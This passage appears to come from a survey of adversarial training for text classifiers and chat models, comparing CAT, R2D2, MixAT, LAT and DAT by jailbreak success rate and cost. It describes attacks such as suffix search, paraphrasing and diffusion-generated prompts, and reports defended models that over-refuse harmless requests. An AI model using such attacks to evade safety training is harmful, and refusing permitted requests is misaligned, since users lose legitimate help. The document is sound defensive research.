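The continuous method, FreeLB, takes gradient steps on the word vectors. The discrete methods use real synonym swaps. Offline methods create the altered texts once and then retrain the network, while online methods attack the current network at every training step. The test ran two search attacks on each text, the paper's own best-first search and an earlier greedy attack called TextFooler, and each attack could run the network up to 2,000 times. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent and training time as a multiple of ordinary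 training time.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Time, IMDB | Time, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuous (FreeLB) | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 12 random versions of each text, offline | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Best-first search, offline | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 58.0 | 28.1 |
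| Worst of 1,000 random versions, online | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 249.3 | 280.4 |
| Best-first search, online | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 270.7 | 215.9 |

Online search gave the best result on every task, but on IMDB it took about 150 times as long as continuous training. Ivgi and Berant's statement that discrete attacks dramatically outperform FreeLB is true of the online methods, but on IMDB FreeLB beat all the offline methods, including one that took over 30 times as long. On BoolQ, FreeLB recovered only 5.8 points, less than a third of the gain from online search.

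Training on twelve random versions of each text matched or beat training on versions found by offline search on the two tasks with long texts, and choosing the random versions did not require running the network. An offline attack finds a network's weaknesses before retraining changes the network, so a careful search may add little over random sampling.

None of this reduced accuracy on unaltered text by much. With online best-first search, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.2% on IMDB and from 84.5% to 86.5% on BoolQ.

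Training on a weaker search produced mild false robustness. Offline training on TextFooler raised IMDB accuracy under TextFooler from 70.2% to 77.5%, but accuracy under best-first search rose only from 49.9% to 52.5%, and accuracy under random swaps fell from 73.1% to 67.7%. Online training on best-first search generalized better. The resulting network kept 81.9% accuracy under a genetic attack, which combines the most harmful texts found so far into new ones and was not used in training, while the ordinary network kept 54.1%.

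The table somewhat favours networks trained on best-first search, because the test uses the same attack. Some of the remaining failures may also not be real mistakes, because a few swaps probably changed the right answer. Graduate students who labelled BoolQ texts for Ivgi and Berant were correct on 89.0% of the originals and 83.5% of the texts altered by best-first search.

### Language models and the cost of real attacks

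For chat models, the usual aim is to refuse harmful requests however the attacker words them. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, so lower is better. The measured rate is a lower bound on the success rate of the strongest possible attack, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under that attack.

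In CAT, the attack looks for a change δ to the word vectors that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely. Training then lowers the average of

log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. The last term is there because a model trained only on the first two can learn to refuse everything.

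R2D2, an earlier method (Mazeika et al., 2024), trains on real suffixes, which are strings of tokens that a search adds to the request. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that each suffix takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for a continuous attack. They estimated that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes over the whole of training.

The gap looks smaller in money. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) estimated in *MixAT* that training a model of the same size costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT, about a tenfold difference. Their R2D2 estimate uses its developers' own training time, and the hardware differed. CAT can also be much quicker than in that comparison, and Fu and Wang used it to train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 13 to 17 minutes. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries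 to reduce the cost further by not updating all of the model's weights.

Xhonneux and colleagues also checked that the attacks were responsible for the gain. A Gemma model trained on the same data without attacks became no more robust. Training with a single attack step worked about as well as training with ten, without the collapse that one-step training causes on images.

They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under suffix search, and suggest that the continuous attack, which takes less compute, could replace suffix search in testing. But the p-value they report, 0.0075, is consistent with a sample of only four models, and all of the models were versions of Gemma trained in the same way.

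Fu and Wang's tests from 2026 cover more models. They used 100 harmful requests and tried each attack prompt five times. The table gives average success rates in per cent for suffix search and for an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. CAT uses neither attack in training. For ordinary requests, the last two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answers over those of an older reference model, corrected for length.

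| Model | Suffix search, before | After CAT | Rewriting, before | After CAT | Preferred answers, before | After CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 64.4 | 7.8 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 41.8 | 5.0 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 46.2 | 15.2 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
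| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

Training on vectors that match no text reduced the success of both text attacks on all six models, often by three quarters or more, so the protection did transfer to real text. But the training also made the answers much worse, especially for Mistral.

Multiple-choice tests can miss this loss. Xhonneux and colleagues note that these tests usually leave out the chat template, the fixed text that marks a user's turn, so a model that refuses nearly everything in a chat can still score well. R2D2 had this problem, and it had partly learned to refuse a style of wording. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user asked politely, and it did the same with harmful requests.

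Fu and Wang's remedy, which follows from their theory, is to penalise differences between the embedding matrix's singular values. With this penalty, Vicuna's share of preferred answers rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while suffix search succeeded slightly more often (16.4%). But on Llama 3.1, the share of preferred answers fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

It is unclear how much the penalty contributed. Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which by itself should help preserve useful answers. Changing the strength of the penalty fivefold made no consistent difference.

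### How far the figures depend on the test

Reported success rates for the same kind of attack vary widely. On an undefended Llama 3 8B, three groups found that suffix search succeeded on 10%, 39% and 47.5% of requests. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Xhonneux and colleagues found that rewriting attacks succeeded on 40% of requests when the model was trained with R2D2 and 10% when it was trained with CAT. Dékány and colleagues found nearly the reverse, 7.5% with R2D2 and 42.5% with CAT. Most of these tests used only 40 requests, so each request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, but chance alone can't explain differences this large. R2D2's sensitivity to the chat template may explain some of the reversal.

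Averages over several attacks can hide a weakness to one of them. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained four models with CAT. Direct requests, human-written attacks and an automatic prompt search each succeeded at most 5% of the time, but suffix search succeeded on 22.5% to 32.5% of requests. Suffix search's success rate fell sharply from 87.5% for Mistral, but it stayed at 32.5% for Llama 2 and rose from 10.0% to 22.5% for Llama 3. Another group's published CAT version of Llama 3 had a rate of 2.5%, so results also vary between training runs.

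Zhang and colleagues tried to improve CAT by weighting each prompt in proportion to exp(loss/τ), which gives more weight to prompts with higher losses. A smaller τ concentrates the training on fewer prompts. With τ = 1 and four losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last prompt gets about 95% of the weight instead of 25%.

On Mistral, this lowered the success rate of suffix search from 32.5% to 17.5%. On Llama 3, one version stopped every attack tested, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. On a Zephyr model trained with a related continuous method, reweighting lowered the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

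Reweighting can only emphasise failures that the training attack has already found. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

### Mixing real and relaxed attacks

Dékány and colleagues tried to cover more of the real threat set with MixAT, which paraphrases half of the harmful requests to make them more persuasive, then runs a continuous attack on the word vectors. This centres the small ball on a real attack instead of the plain request. The rest of the training uses plain requests, as CAT does.

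They also tested each component alone, a version that kept the two attacks separate, and a version in which 10% of the training prompts had real suffixes. The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr in per cent. The "Any attack" column gives the share of requests for which at least one of seven types of attack succeeded. The next column shows how many harmless but risky-looking requests the model answered.

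| Training | Suffix search | Paraphrasing | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 | – |
| R2D2 (suffixes) | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 | $192 |
| CAT (continuous) | 12.5 | 25.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 | $20 |
| Paraphrases | 55.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 | $9 |
| Continuous and paraphrases, separately | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 | – |
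| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | $11 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 2.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | $80 |

Training on one type of real attack protected well against that type and poorly against others. R2D2 stopped every suffix but only about a quarter of the paraphrases, while training on paraphrases protected well against paraphrases but poorly against suffixes. CAT protected more evenly but was still weak against some attacks. Training on both continuous attacks and paraphrases fixed most of these weaknesses.

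MixAT used less compute than CAT mainly because it ran for 300 training steps instead of 760, although each step took about 50% longer. Adding suffixes increased training compute roughly eightfold, even though only a tenth of the prompts had them.

Training worked better when the paraphrases came from attacks on the current model. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated them all in advance on the original model, the share of requests broken by at least one attack rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (The text gives 12.5% for Zephyr but the table gives 15.0%, a difference of one request.) Ivgi and Berant had already found that generating attacks during training worked better for text classifiers.

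Latent adversarial training (LAT), in which the attacker changes hidden-layer activations instead of word vectors, gave less consistent results. A published LAT version of Llama 3 8B failed on 40% of requests under at least one attack, but the figure was 67.5% when Dékány and colleagues retrained the model with the official code. They also found it hard to make Zephyr robust with LAT without making it much less useful.

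### Prompts that look natural

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, broke most of these defences with a new type of attack. They generated prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the beginning of a harmful answer, the diffusion model writes requests that could plausibly have come before it. The attack needs no gradients from the target model, and its prompts transferred between models far better than suffixes did.

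Hu and colleagues trained their own models on such prompts and added a continuous attack. They call the method distributional adversarial training (DAT). The table shows attack success rates (%) on Llama 3 8B for 100 harmful requests. The "random variations" attack tries many small random edits to the request.

| Training | Suffix search | Rewriting | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
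|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Without the generated prompts, models trained with CAT and MixAT would look almost fully robust. Dékány and colleagues reported that at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests for MixAT with suffixes on this model and on 5% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Hu and colleagues found 77% and 75%. They used different requests and a different judge, but the other attacks in their test succeeded on at most 5% of requests for either model, so the generated prompts account for nearly all of the increase.

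Hu and colleagues argue that these failures occur because the training data contain too few ways of asking, so the model never learns to refuse the others. They argue that how well the training attack searches the area around each request has little to do with it. When they removed CAT's radius limit and limited only the number of attack steps, CAT was still vulnerable to generated prompts. In a separate experiment with DAT, increasing the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

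The quality of those prompts mattered more than their number. With settings adjusted so that the models answered the same number of harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of the generated-prompt attacks, while training on the 16 least effective stopped 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour stopped 46%.

Continuous attacks still helped a lot. With training on generated prompts alone, random variations succeeded on 88% of requests. Adding the continuous attack reduced this to zero and lowered the success rate of suffixes from 20% to 8%. The two kinds of training seem to address different weaknesses, as they did in MixAT.

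The comparison favours DAT because its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the strongest test attack, though the harmful requests used in training and testing came from different collections. The other methods had not trained on this kind of attack. DAT did slightly worse than CAT on suffix search, which DAT had not trained on.
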